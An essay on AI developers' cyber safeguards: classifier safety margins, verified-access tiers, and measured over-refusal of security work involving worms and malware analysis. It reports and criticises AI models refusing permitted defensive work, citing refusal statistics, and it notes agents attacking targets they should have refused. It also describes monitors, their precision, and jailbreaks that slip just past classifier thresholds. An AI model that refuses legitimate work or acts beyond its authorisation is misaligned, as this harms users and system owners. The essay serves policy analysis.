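Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

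Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and 20 of the 1,000 people asking about worms mean harm. Blocking every score above 60 might stop 17 of the 20 but also block 30 harmless requests. Lowering the limit to 40 might stop 19 but block 200 harmless requests, so the developer would turn away 170 more legitimate users to stop two more malicious ones. That would be a bad trade if all 1,000 people wanted to know how the Morris worm spread, but quite possibly a good one if they wanted code.

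Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a second use for the margin. Many jailbreaks get a user only slightly past the point where blocking starts, so if the margin is wide, these jailbreaks mostly give access to requests that were probably harmless anyway.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so that it could release the model's other abilities widely. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and it concluded that the researchers had unlocked only routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier to block that work, widening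 the margin further. The controls ended on 30 June, and Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging.

Anthropic's own estimate of the danger was not the only factor in where the line was drawn. A developer that has just lost its best model for over two weeks has a strong reason to block too much, and the malware analysts whose work is blocked as a result have no comparable influence.

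When Fable 5 blocks a request, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. According to the July version of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the classifiers on Opus and Sonnet blocked only prohibited use and high-risk dual use. If Fable 5 blocks an analyst's harmless question, the analyst should therefore usually still get an answer, though from a weaker model. Both models should block a request for a worm. Verification can lift the block on high-risk dual use for Opus and Sonnet, but the standard application can't lift the block on prohibited use.

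Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5 percent of sessions triggered the safeguards on average. Most sessions presumably had nothing to do with security, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a security analyst would trigger them. Anthropic also described the categories as the intended behaviour of Fable 5's classifiers at the time and warned that they might change, so some may not apply to Fable 5.2.

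### OpenAI's three categories

OpenAI had published its own categories in February 2026 in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, a safety report on a coding model. As a precaution, the company treated the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability.

- **Low-risk dual use** covers legitimate or educational requests that could plausibly help an attacker. The model answers these in full.
- **High-risk dual use** covers complex attack techniques, scanning on a large scale and using AI agents to search for flaws, as long as nobody deploys malware or does damage. The model gives a safe completion, meaning the most helpful answer it can without the high-risk information. OpenAI may also send the request to a less capable model or invite the user to apply for verified access.
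- **Harmful actions** are unauthorised or destructive acts against other people's systems, including the use of executable malware. The model refuses or steers the user elsewhere, and repeated attempts can cost the user their access.

OpenAI's account of high-risk dual use isn't entirely consistent. It trained the model to withhold high-risk information, but also promised logged-in users access to the advanced capabilities by default, with identity checks only for those who use them often. The two statements may describe different parts of the system, but a user would still struggle to predict how it will respond to a given request.

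A working worm is executable malware, so it belongs in OpenAI's category of harmful actions even though OpenAI doesn't name worms there. However, OpenAI's definition mentions third-party systems, a condition Anthropic's doesn't have. Read strictly, OpenAI's definition would exclude a worm that never leaves the researcher's own laboratory. OpenAI probably doesn't intend this, since it also trained the model to refuse operational help with creating malware. The strict reading would also be hard to apply, because a worm written for a laboratory can spread just as well outside one.

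The February threat model was also a rather poor fit for worms. OpenAI focused on long, coordinated campaigns such as espionage, which it distinguished from everyday crime involving phishing or basic malware. A worm can start as one person's short project and do as much harm as one of these campaigns.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree most clearly about reverse engineering malware, which is much of what malware analysts do. OpenAI lists it, along with penetration testing, among the uses that its verified-access programme supports. There is a reasonable case for restricting it. A captured worm is often in machine code, which few people can read. If an assistant turns it into readable source code, an analyst can understand it more quickly, but an attacker who has the same sample can also modify it more easily. The case for restriction is weaker for a worm like Shai-Hulud, whose source code is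 already public.

The two companies may differ less in practice than in their written policies. Fable 5's safety margin can block analysis that Anthropic calls benign. An ordinary OpenAI customer who analyses malware only occasionally may never need verification. OpenAI also concedes that its experts can disagree about borderline cases.

OpenAI checks conversations in two steps. A fast classifier flags those about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then assigns the flagged content to a category. The word "worm" might trigger the slower check, but it shouldn't cause a refusal on its own.

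### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI had moved from precaution to a firm judgement that GPT-6 Astra was its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. This rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws and attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three catastrophic scenarios. One is the development of a "wormable" exploit against a widely used system, meaning an exploit that a worm could use to spread from machine to machine. The others are the disruption of critical infrastructure and a major intrusion into international finance. For each, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the skill, time, money or effort an attacker needs, which is essentially a question about uplift.

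OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter boundary for accounts it considers higher-risk. This boundary rules out most of the dual-use help the model would normally give. OpenAI monitors more of these users' activity across conversations, which partly addresses the problem of someone requesting a worm in pieces.

A malware analyst's history is full of malware, so an automated system that looks for worrying patterns could easily rate an incident responder as higher-risk in the middle of an outbreak. The stricter boundary would then remove help that a casual user still gets. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool, accepts that it will restrict some valuable defensive work, and offers verified access as the remedy.

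Some of the new rules concern the model's own conduct. A coding agent can run programs as well as write them, so it could attack a machine that its user never mentioned. A rule about what an assistant may explain wouldn't cover this, because nobody has asked for anything harmful. OpenAI added a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs of such an attack and can pause or end the task.

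OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned customers that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than the company ultimately wanted, and might interrupt work with no obvious connection to security. Like Anthropic, OpenAI knowingly accepted some over-refusal at launch. But the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna kept the previous generation's safeguards because OpenAI rated those models High, not Critical. The same question about a worm can therefore be handled differently depending on which model the user chose.

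OpenAI has since moved some of the more dangerous work to a specialised model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, announced on 5 November, describes a model that finds flaws and confirms that attackers could exploit them. OpenAI trained it to stay within the scope that researchers set, which could reduce the risk that a penetration test spreads beyond its authorised targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has its own chapter on safeguards, so Astra's September rules are no longer the company's most recent.

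### General principles

Both companies also publish broader principles for their models' behaviour. In January 2026, Anthropic released a constitution that describes the values the company wants Claude to have, and it uses the document in training. One of the constitution's few absolute prohibitions covers offensive cyber work that could cause substantial damage, so no justification from a user should persuade Claude to write a destructive worm.

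For most other requests, the constitution relies on judgement. It suggests that Claude imagine a thousand people sending the same message and choose the response that works best as a policy for all of them. Claude can answer some questions even if most of the people asking are malicious, because the answers could do little harm, but it should refuse others even if only one person in a thousand, or in a million, would misuse the answer.

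The formula for expected harm gives a similar result. In the earlier example of debugging a nearly finished worm, an honest majority isn't enough to make the request safe, because each answer would still add about $4,900 of expected harm if only one in 10,000 people asking were malicious.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to create or distribute malware, or to build automated tools that compromise many systems without permission. It exempts lawful security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test. The Toronto team, working on its own isolated network, might well have complied with the policy, yet Fable 5's classifiers should have blocked its requests for help with the worm. Anthropic says a block doesn't in itself mean the user has broken the rules.

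The versions of OpenAI's Model Spec (its equivalent of the constitution) published in 2025 distinguish general information about a dangerous subject from detailed, actionable instructions. They also tell the model to become more cautious when a user reveals a harmful purpose.

Another OpenAI provision should be more useful to malware analysts. OpenAI tells its models not to refuse to analyse or transform material that the user has supplied, except for a narrow class of prohibited content or where the result would add something hazardous that wasn't already there. Someone who pastes in a worm and asks what it does has already supplied the dangerous part. This principle supports Anthropic's decision to treat reverse engineering as benign, at least when the sample is already readable. The support is weaker for machine code, because producing a readable version could itself count as adding something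 hazardous.

### Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Google's December 2024 Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans content that facilitates malware. Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes, among others, and where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. These exceptions could cover everything a malware analyst or teacher would want, but neither can tell from the policy what Gemini will answer.

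Meta's 2025 acceptable use policy for its Llama 4 models explicitly forbids users to create computer viruses or help others do so. Since the policy concerns creation, explaining an existing virus should be allowed. Llama 4 is an open-weight model, so Meta can't see most of what people ask it. The ban therefore does little to prevent violations, though it gives Meta grounds for legal action afterwards.

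xAI has put more emphasis on intent. According to its 2025 model card for Grok 4, the company wanted the model to refuse requests that show a clear intention to cause serious harm, including by hacking, while still answering sensitive questions. This works well for a user who announces a plan to infect a hospital. It is a poor fit for worms in general, because somebody can ask for a spreading routine without giving any reason, and because an author who means well can still lose control of the result, as Morris did.

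The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what people use the software for and has no rule about malware. Users still have to obey the law, and China's criminal code punishes people who deliberately make and spread computer viruses if the consequences are serious. Moonshot took a different approach by removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and for an open-weight model this may matter more than any written policy.

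None of these general policies distinguishes between explaining, changing and writing a worm. They date from 2024 and 2025, and the companies may have made them more specific since. If a policy only bans "malware", the model's response in nearly every case an analyst would care about depends on its training.

### Explaining, annotating and repairing a worm

Suppose an analyst has captured a worm and asks what the routine that copies it does, then asks for notes on each part of the code. Later the analyst says the sample crashes in the lab and asks for a version that runs.

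The explanation is malware reverse engineering, which Anthropic's categories allow. OpenAI's Model Spec supports it too, although an analyst who does this work daily might have to join the verified-access programme. The annotations are the same kind of work and are much like what the Berkeley and MIT teams did in 1988.

Annotating a worm's code can, however, help someone repair it. If the copying routine contains a mistake, thorough notes will include it, and a competent programmer may need nothing more to correct it. This hardly matters with an old worm. Histories of the Morris worm often mention its design flaw, which was that it reinfected machines too often. The risk is greater with a worm from last week, but its analyst also has a good reason to ask about the mistake, since a worm that can't spread is much less urgent. An assistant can confirm that the routine fails and explain what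 this means for the outbreak, but working out the correction goes beyond analysis.

Both companies' rules prohibit helping with the request for a running version. Anthropic prohibits debugging malware, though it lists debugging in general as benign and the skills involved are identical. Under OpenAI's rules, the result would be executable malware, and the repair would add something the analyst's file didn't contain. These rules are consistent with the earlier analysis of uplift, in which fixing the last broken part helped an attacker so much.

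The analyst can fairly object that watching a program run is a standard part of malware analysis and reveals things that reading the code can miss. Under Anthropic's categories, the analyst does lose something useful. But a sample can also crash because of the laboratory, for example when the simulated computer lacks an ordinary component that the worm relies on. Helping to set up the laboratory is general IT work, and the change stays there, whereas a repair to the worm spreads with it.

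All three requests contain the same hostile code, so a classifier that reacts mainly to the code will treat them alike. If its safety margin is wide, it may block the explanation as well as the repair. OpenAI's reasoning monitor can do better because it also examines what the model has written, and a paragraph about a worm is easy to tell from a working copy. The model should be able to make the same distinction from one message to the next. A real analyst could easily ask for the repair, so the request is only weak evidence of malice, and the assistant can decline it and keep explaining the sample.

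## Telling who is asking and whether they are authorised

A malware analyst and a criminal can send an assistant the same worm with the same question. Developers want the assistant to help the analyst and refuse the criminal, so they look beyond the request for evidence of the user's intent, authorisation or identity. Evidence of one does not establish the others, though people often confuse the three.

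### Intent, authorisation and identity

Identity is who a person is, intent is what they want to achieve, and authorisation is permission from the owner of the system the work will affect. Welchia's author apparently meant well but had no permission from the US Navy. A company's administrator may be known by name and have full permission, but still be planning revenge on the employer.

OpenAI requires its approved security users to accept a policy that treats intent and authorisation separately. The policy forbids dual-use work with a malicious purpose, and it also forbids well-meant work that lacks the owner's permission or goes beyond it.

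An assistant can only infer intent from the user's words, files and earlier messages. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could be the first step towards either a patch or an attack. Attackers also make many ordinary requests. The group described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* asked for help with browser extensions and a sample privacy policy.

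Authorisation is a plainer matter of fact, but Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* that AI agents have no reliable way to confirm it. An agent with network access can at least examine the target, and the researchers want it to do this before deciding, because a harmless test copy may carry a real website's name. Under their proposal, agents would always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power and transport systems, always help with obvious practice targets, and judge everything else by context. In 800 trial runs against realistic targets that agents should have refused to attack, the agents examined the target and then refused only 18 times. Even a perfect examination would show who owned the system but not whether the owner had agreed to the attack.

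Worms make authorisation harder still, because the builder needs consent from the owner of every machine the worm could reach. In practice, this means keeping the worm in a closed laboratory, which an assistant can't inspect. Permission matters much less for malware analysis, since reading a captured sample doesn't affect anyone else's system.

A developer can check identity fairly well by asking for documents before the conversation starts. Knowing who someone is doesn't show what they intend or whether a system's owner has agreed, but it makes them easier to hold responsible.

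### What a stated purpose is worth

Linder and colleagues consider stated purpose unreliable on its own. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one in 100 people asking about a worm intends harm. Suppose also that 90 percent of the honest people say their work is defensive, and 60 percent of the malicious ones falsely say the same. A claim of defensive work then lowers the probability that the person intends harm only from one in 100 to about one in 150.

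Suppose instead that the developer checks documents and work history, and that 60 percent of honest applicants pass but only 3 percent of malicious ones do. About one in 2,000 approved users would then intend harm. This is far better, but the developer also turns away 40 percent of honest applicants.

A stated purpose is still useful for deciding what to put in an answer. An incident responder who needs to know which passwords to replace probably doesn't need to know how the worm copies itself. The assistant also has reason to doubt a stated purpose that doesn't match the request, such as when someone who claims to be writing a detection rule asks how to make the worm spread faster. But claiming authorisation doesn't reliably help honest users, since experiments have found that it makes some assistants refuse more often.

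### How verified access works

Verified access moves the checking out of the conversation. The details vary, but the process usually runs like this:

1. The applicant proves who they are, with a government document for a person or registration details for an organisation.
2. The applicant describes the work and, for riskier work, gives evidence of already doing it professionally.
3. The applicant accepts rules on use and agrees to protect the account from thieves.
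4. The developer approves a particular level of access or refuses.
5. The developer loosens the safeguards for that account, and an organisation's administrator chooses which employees get the benefit.
6. The developer monitors what approved users do and can withdraw access.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) compares the approval step to banks' "know your customer" checks. It suggests allowing access to the riskiest models only from secured terminals inside controlled buildings. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) similarly applies stricter vetting and monitoring to more powerful or more permissive models.

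### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme had a single level of access until October 2026, when the company divided it into three tiers and added its Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the tiers as follows, where a red team is a group that attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to test them.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
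|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, detection rules, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, building attack tools, writing exploits | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
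| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

Red Team Access requires more evidence. A company's in-house team must show that its employer has an established security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team must also provide certificates, published work or a redacted test report, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An established testing firm can rely on an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither needs, among other things, two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old.

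For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant in depth with the US government. Applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and must explain which activities the Red Team tier doesn't allow.

The confirmation about approving tests is the closest Anthropic comes to checking authorisation. It is only a promise about future tests, but a registered company has more to lose by breaking it than an anonymous user does.

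Organisations must also promise to secure their accounts, because anyone who steals an approved account gets its privileges. For Defense Access, users need a second proof of identity when they log in, and the organisation must replace its API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require login methods that resist phishing and will stop accepting long-lived keys. The two higher tiers also require company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks.

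Anthropic normally keeps the data of everyone in the programme to look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without Anthropic keeping their data.

Approval initially covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A firm that cleans up outbreaks for clients needs a separate approval, which takes about a week. Only the firm's own staff may use the model, and clients may receive only the finished work. A firm that hasn't arranged this approval before an outbreak would lose time waiting for it.

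In every tier, Anthropic prohibits the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Worms aren't on this list, and Anthropic doesn't state whether any tier permits building self-spreading code. In July, its prohibited list still included self-spreading mechanisms, which the standard application couldn't unlock. Its general Usage Policy also still applies. It seems safest to assume that the July prohibition still holds, although an applicant could argue that a worm for a closed laboratory counts as an attack tool under Red Team Access. A team like the one in Toronto would have to ask.

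Malware analysis, by contrast, is in the lowest tier. This is slightly awkward, because Anthropic had called the same work benign in July. An early October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warned unverified users that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis. Analysts can still try without applying, but Anthropic's position is now closer to OpenAI's than the July categories suggested.

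### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now calls the programme Daybreak. Its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, covers defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and writing detection rules. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploit development, and gives approved organisations access to specialised security models.

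Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and set up a physical security key, a device that proves who they are when they log in. Completing every step doesn't guarantee approval. Organisations describe their security capabilities, the work they want to do and the accounts they will use. Red requires a separate, stricter review. OpenAI gives no standard review time. Approval doesn't exempt anyone from data retention. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that more permissive models might come with limits on such exemptions.

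OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with two linked requests. In the first, a user asks for a working demonstration of an attack on a published flaw. With ordinary access, the request is blocked or refused, possibly with an offer of safer help such as a version check or detection rules. For an approved defender, the same model writes the demonstration and a vulnerable server to test it on. In the second request, the user asks to try the attack on a live system. The model refuses even the approved defender and offers to help check systems the user owns, while the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber carries out the request.

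OpenAI presents the examples as authorised work, but nothing in either request indicates that the owner gave permission. In effect, the account's approval takes the place of evidence about the particular target, and the user remains responsible for staying within what the owner allowed.

A higher access level can also make little difference to what a model will do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test using advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with standard access and 2.0 percent with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent with Red. Blue removed the separate safeguards around the model, but the model's own training still led it to refuse. OpenAI doesn't list malware analysis among the test's subjects, so Blue may help a malware analyst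 much more than these figures suggest.

Blue approval also doesn't loosen the safeguards on every model. In September, OpenAI expected to let Blue users do advanced security work with Astra after an initial group of testers. In November, Astra and GPT-6.2 still had their standard safeguards for Blue users, so an analyst who wanted fewer refusals had to use an older or less capable model, such as GPT-6 Sol.

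When the programme began, OpenAI listed creating malware among the things it would still prevent, which appears to rule out building a worm. In May it also listed deploying malware and attacking third-party systems. Its more recent description of Daybreak doesn't mention worms, but limits all work to systems the user owns or has explicit permission to test.

### The blocked Shai-Hulud analyst

In May 2026 AppSec Santa, a one-person security research practice, published an account of passing Anthropic's earlier, simpler checks. The analyst had a sample of a Shai-Hulud variant that searched its victims' machines for AI coding tools. Claude Code was one of those tools, so the analyst asked it to explain part of the sample. Claude Code refused and gave a link to the verification programme.

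The analyst applied at noon, citing an article they had published about the worm, along with reports from several security companies. They received approval at 3:27 p.m., asked the same question again and got the explanation.

This was a good outcome and shows that verification can work within hours, but it is one person's account, with the original question reconstructed from memory. The applicant also had published work to show, and the programme was only weeks old. In the worked example from the first section, infections would grow by about 6 percent in three and a half hours, but would more than double in the two days that Anthropic now allows for a Defense Access decision. Responders should therefore apply before they need access.

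The analyst thought the original block was right, because a classifier can't tell someone writing a detection rule from someone writing a worm. That seems too generous to the block, since the request was benign under Anthropic's own July categories. The review established that the requester was a real person with a public record, but the explanation would have been about as safe to give without that check.

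### People who don't qualify

The application can be routine paperwork for a security company but much harder for a student, a hobbyist or a teacher at a small school. Anthropic's programme isn't available on its free plan, and OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a hardware key. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out student cards and employee badges as proof of identity. A student with a passport can still apply, but one who has only just begun to study malware will have little security work to describe.

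Universities can apply as organisations, and Defense Access has no default limit on users, so a teacher could in principle get access for a whole class. But an administrator of the university's account has to submit the application. Individuals can't get either company's higher tiers through the normal process, however skilled they are.

Researchers in poorer countries have further problems. A subscription and a security key cost more relative to wages, and professional certificates are expensive everywhere. Anthropic also considers the law where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could divert its access or force it to hand access over. These are reasonable concerns about some governments, but they count against researchers who didn't choose those governments. The 150 additional organisations that Anthropic gave access to Mythos in June came from 15 countries, according to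 Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

Developers reply that much defensive work needs no approval, including reviewing code, patching known flaws and sorting security alerts. They add that people who can't get direct access to a model can still benefit from it through products that others build on it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security tools that run Mythos in the background and return only a patch or an alert, so users can't steer the model towards an attack. It also announces $35 million in credits for open-source security.

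OpenAI plans to reach small hospitals, schools and water utilities through intermediaries such as security contractors. It has also offered free credits and technical help, and in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* it promises to extend this support to partner countries. The programme already includes thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to company figures reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*.

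These measures should help a water utility a good deal, though TechInformed points out that relying on intermediaries shifts more of the oversight risk onto them. The measures do less for someone learning malware analysis, because a tool that returns a finished patch doesn't teach anyone to read a worm's code. Students benefit much more from what the ordinary assistant will explain without verification.

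### Privacy

An applicant has to trust several organisations with sensitive information. Persona, an outside contractor, collects and holds the ID and selfie for Anthropic. Willison (2026) noted in April that OpenAI also used Persona to process government IDs for Trusted Access. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* describes what OpenAI requires as "extended personally identifying information".

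Anthropic promises to use the verification data only to confirm identity and meet legal and safety obligations, and not to train models on it. Its staff can view the records when necessary, such as during an appeal, but the company doesn't copy the images to its own systems. It may have to disclose data if it receives a valid legal demand. This could deter a researcher who studies malware used by their own government and may have good reason to work under a pseudonym.

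Keeping conversations can also put confidential information at risk, because a captured sample or a company's logs may contain details about the victims. Developers reply that they can't detect misuse by an approved user without seeing what the user does. This argument is strong when the work is something like exploit development, where approval removes an important safeguard. Anthropic is preparing a system that would let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which could partly address the confidentiality concern.

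Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts that identity checks may drive some users to other services. Users who switch to an open-weight model on their own computer gain privacy, and the developer can no longer see what they are doing.

### Misuse by approved users

Verification can't guarantee that an approved user will behave well. An employee may have a grievance, sell access or be careless, and an attacker may take over the account. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and OpenAI also relies on other safeguards.

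A person's record is also an uncertain guide to what they will do. Marcus Hutchins, who halted the WannaCry worm in 2017, blogged under a pseudonym at the time and later pleaded guilty to helping create banking malware when he was younger. A background check would not have predicted that he was about to stop a worm, and a strict one that uncovered his past might have excluded him. A lenient check would have approved him even though he had helped write malware.

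Verification can also fail. In August, OpenAI removed Blue access from some individual accounts after correcting a technical error in its checks, and asked the affected users to reapply.

Developers reply that verification is only one layer. Security keys make accounts harder to steal, limits on the number of users contain the damage, and monitoring can catch an insider who got through the application process. Insiders also know that the developer has their names, which should deter some of them.

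How useful it is to verify a user's identity depends on what access permits. If a dishonest analyst gets an explanation of a worm they already have, little has changed. If a verified person gets help to build a new worm and releases it, knowing their name may help a prosecutor but won't stop the copies from spreading. Verification is therefore a reasonable basis for allowing malware analysis and many kinds of authorised testing, but a poor one for helping to build self-spreading code. If an AI developer ever permits that, it will need a way to check the laboratory as well as the researcher.

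### Who decides who is a defender

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to an early version of Mythos. Anthropic and OpenAI were in effect choosing which security companies could use the strongest tools and which had to compete without them. Both were also selling those tools and considering stock-market listings.

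*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) warns that keeping a model closed makes defence depend on "a vendor's private allocation decisions". It treats verified access as a middle position between keeping the model closed and releasing it to everyone. This is fair, but verified access still requires someone to decide which applicants to approve.

OpenAI says it shouldn't centrally decide who gets to defend themselves. It wants clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it can automate over time. But it also currently considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security field. That criterion is less objective. It favours well-known companies, and a newcomer would find it hard to prove they meet it.

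The companies also differ in how they treat people they reject. In August, OpenAI's verification allowed no retries or appeals, and its support staff couldn't explain individual results. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days, and in July it admitted that it would sometimes decline eligible people by mistake and offered an appeal form. But reapplying is of little use to applicants who don't know why they were rejected.

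*Asymmetry by Design* raises the possibility that an independent body, rather than the developer, could accredit security experts. Anthropic already accepts some outside accreditations as evidence. An independent body could publish its criteria, hear appeals and give researchers a single approval that several developers accept. It would have less commercial reason than a developer to favour large customers, though established professionals might write the rules to suit themselves. It would also need to recognise people whose best evidence of expertise is a good analysis of a worm rather than an employer or a certificate.

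## How assistants behave in practice

People who study worms without verified access depend on the ordinary assistant, which can mistakenly refuse a legitimate request or help with a harmful one. Researchers have measured both mistakes for security work in general, but have barely begun to measure them for worms.

### A student defence competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined how three models responded to 2,390 prompts that students wrote during the competition: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3. Because the competition authorised all of the students' work, the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which supplies data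 and tests to AI developers.

The models refused 12.2 percent of the prompts. Claude refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 6.6 percent. Much of the refused work is what defenders do during an outbreak. The models refused 34.3 percent of requests about malware analysis and 18.9 percent of those about incident response, but none about reading logs. The highest rate, 43.8 percent, was for hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack. Most requests of that kind seem unlikely to help an attacker.

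The models refused 30.5 percent of prompts that contained a word common in descriptions of attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 percent of the rest. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict refusals. Given one refused prompt and one answered prompt, a program that used only the presence of an attack word or a claim of authorisation picked out the refused one 57 percent of the time, little better than guessing. A program that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt did so 83 percent of the time. The models seem to have learned to refuse whatever resembles a harmful request in its general meaning, not just prompts with particular words. Questions about malware nearly always resemble harmful requests in this way.

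Students who said they were authorised, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team, were refused 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for everyone else. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with attackers' lies. Removing the claim from the refused prompts reduced the rate to 13.7 percent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because models often answer a repeated question differently, so some of those prompts might have succeeded on a second try anyway. Prompts that combined a claim of authorisation with an attack word were refused 50 percent of the time, but judging from the other published rates, that figure is based on only about ten prompts.

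The study has other limits. All three models date from 2024, and developers have since changed their models and filters a great deal. Some refusals were also more defensible than others. One refused prompt asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, which an attacker could use just as well as a student.

Campbell and colleagues found refusals by searching the responses for phrases such as "I can't help". To check this method, three of them read 200 responses and judged 35 percent to be refusals, while the search had flagged 50 percent. They concluded that their published rates are upper bounds, but this may not be true of the overall rate. The search flagged only 12.2 percent of the full set, so flagged responses must have been overrepresented among the 200. The published agreement figures imply that the search was wrong about 35 of the 100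 responses it flagged and missed 5 refusals among the other 100. At the same error rates in the full set, the false flags and missed refusals would almost cancel out, leaving the overall rate at about 12 percent. The rate for malware analysis would fall to about 26 percent.

Nobody separated out the prompts about worms. The search terms for malware analysis included "virus" but not "worm", so a question about a worm counted as malware analysis only if it contained one of those terms.

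### Recall, precision and base rates

Recall and precision measure how well a safety classifier works. Recall is the share of dangerous items it flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are dangerous. A classifier that flagged everything would have perfect recall but very low precision.

OpenAI runs two automatic checks on conversations with GPT-5.3-Codex, and it published the recall and precision of the slower one, a monitor. On the model's answers, the monitor had a recall of 88.8 percent and a precision of 24.1 percent. This means that for every 100 dangerous answers, it flagged about 89, along with roughly 280 others that it should not have flagged. On users' prompts, recall was 77.8 percent and precision was 37.1 percent.

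OpenAI made the test deliberately hard, building it partly from attacks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and partly from borderline cases. OpenAI chose to favour recall and accepted that the monitor would sometimes block low-risk work. Testers still found content that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. They spent 2,151 hours searching, and OpenAI confirmed 132 of their 279 reports.

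Low precision also makes a system less secure. OpenAI lists it among the remaining risks because false alarms give reviewers more to check, so a real attacker can go unnoticed for longer.

An example with invented numbers shows why precision is so often low. Of 10,000 security requests, 1 percent are harmful. A filter catches 90 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It blocks 90 harmful requests and 495 legitimate ones, so about 85 percent of the requests it blocks are legitimate. Legitimate requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many errors. The table shows how the same filter performs when the share of harmful requests changes.

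| Harmful share of 10,000 requests | Harmful requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |

OpenAI's 24.1 percent figure doesn't apply to everyday traffic, because the share of dangerous answers and the difficulty of the harmless ones are different there.

The average error rate also doesn't show who gets blocked. Suppose that 300 of the legitimate requests in the example concern malware analysis and that the filter blocks a third of them. Those requests then account for 100 of the 495 mistaken blocks, and the error rate for everyone else is about 4 percent. A developer looking at the overall rate would conclude that the filter rarely blocks legitimate requests. Fable 5's wide safety margin probably affected analysts disproportionately in the same way.

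### Tests of 2026 models

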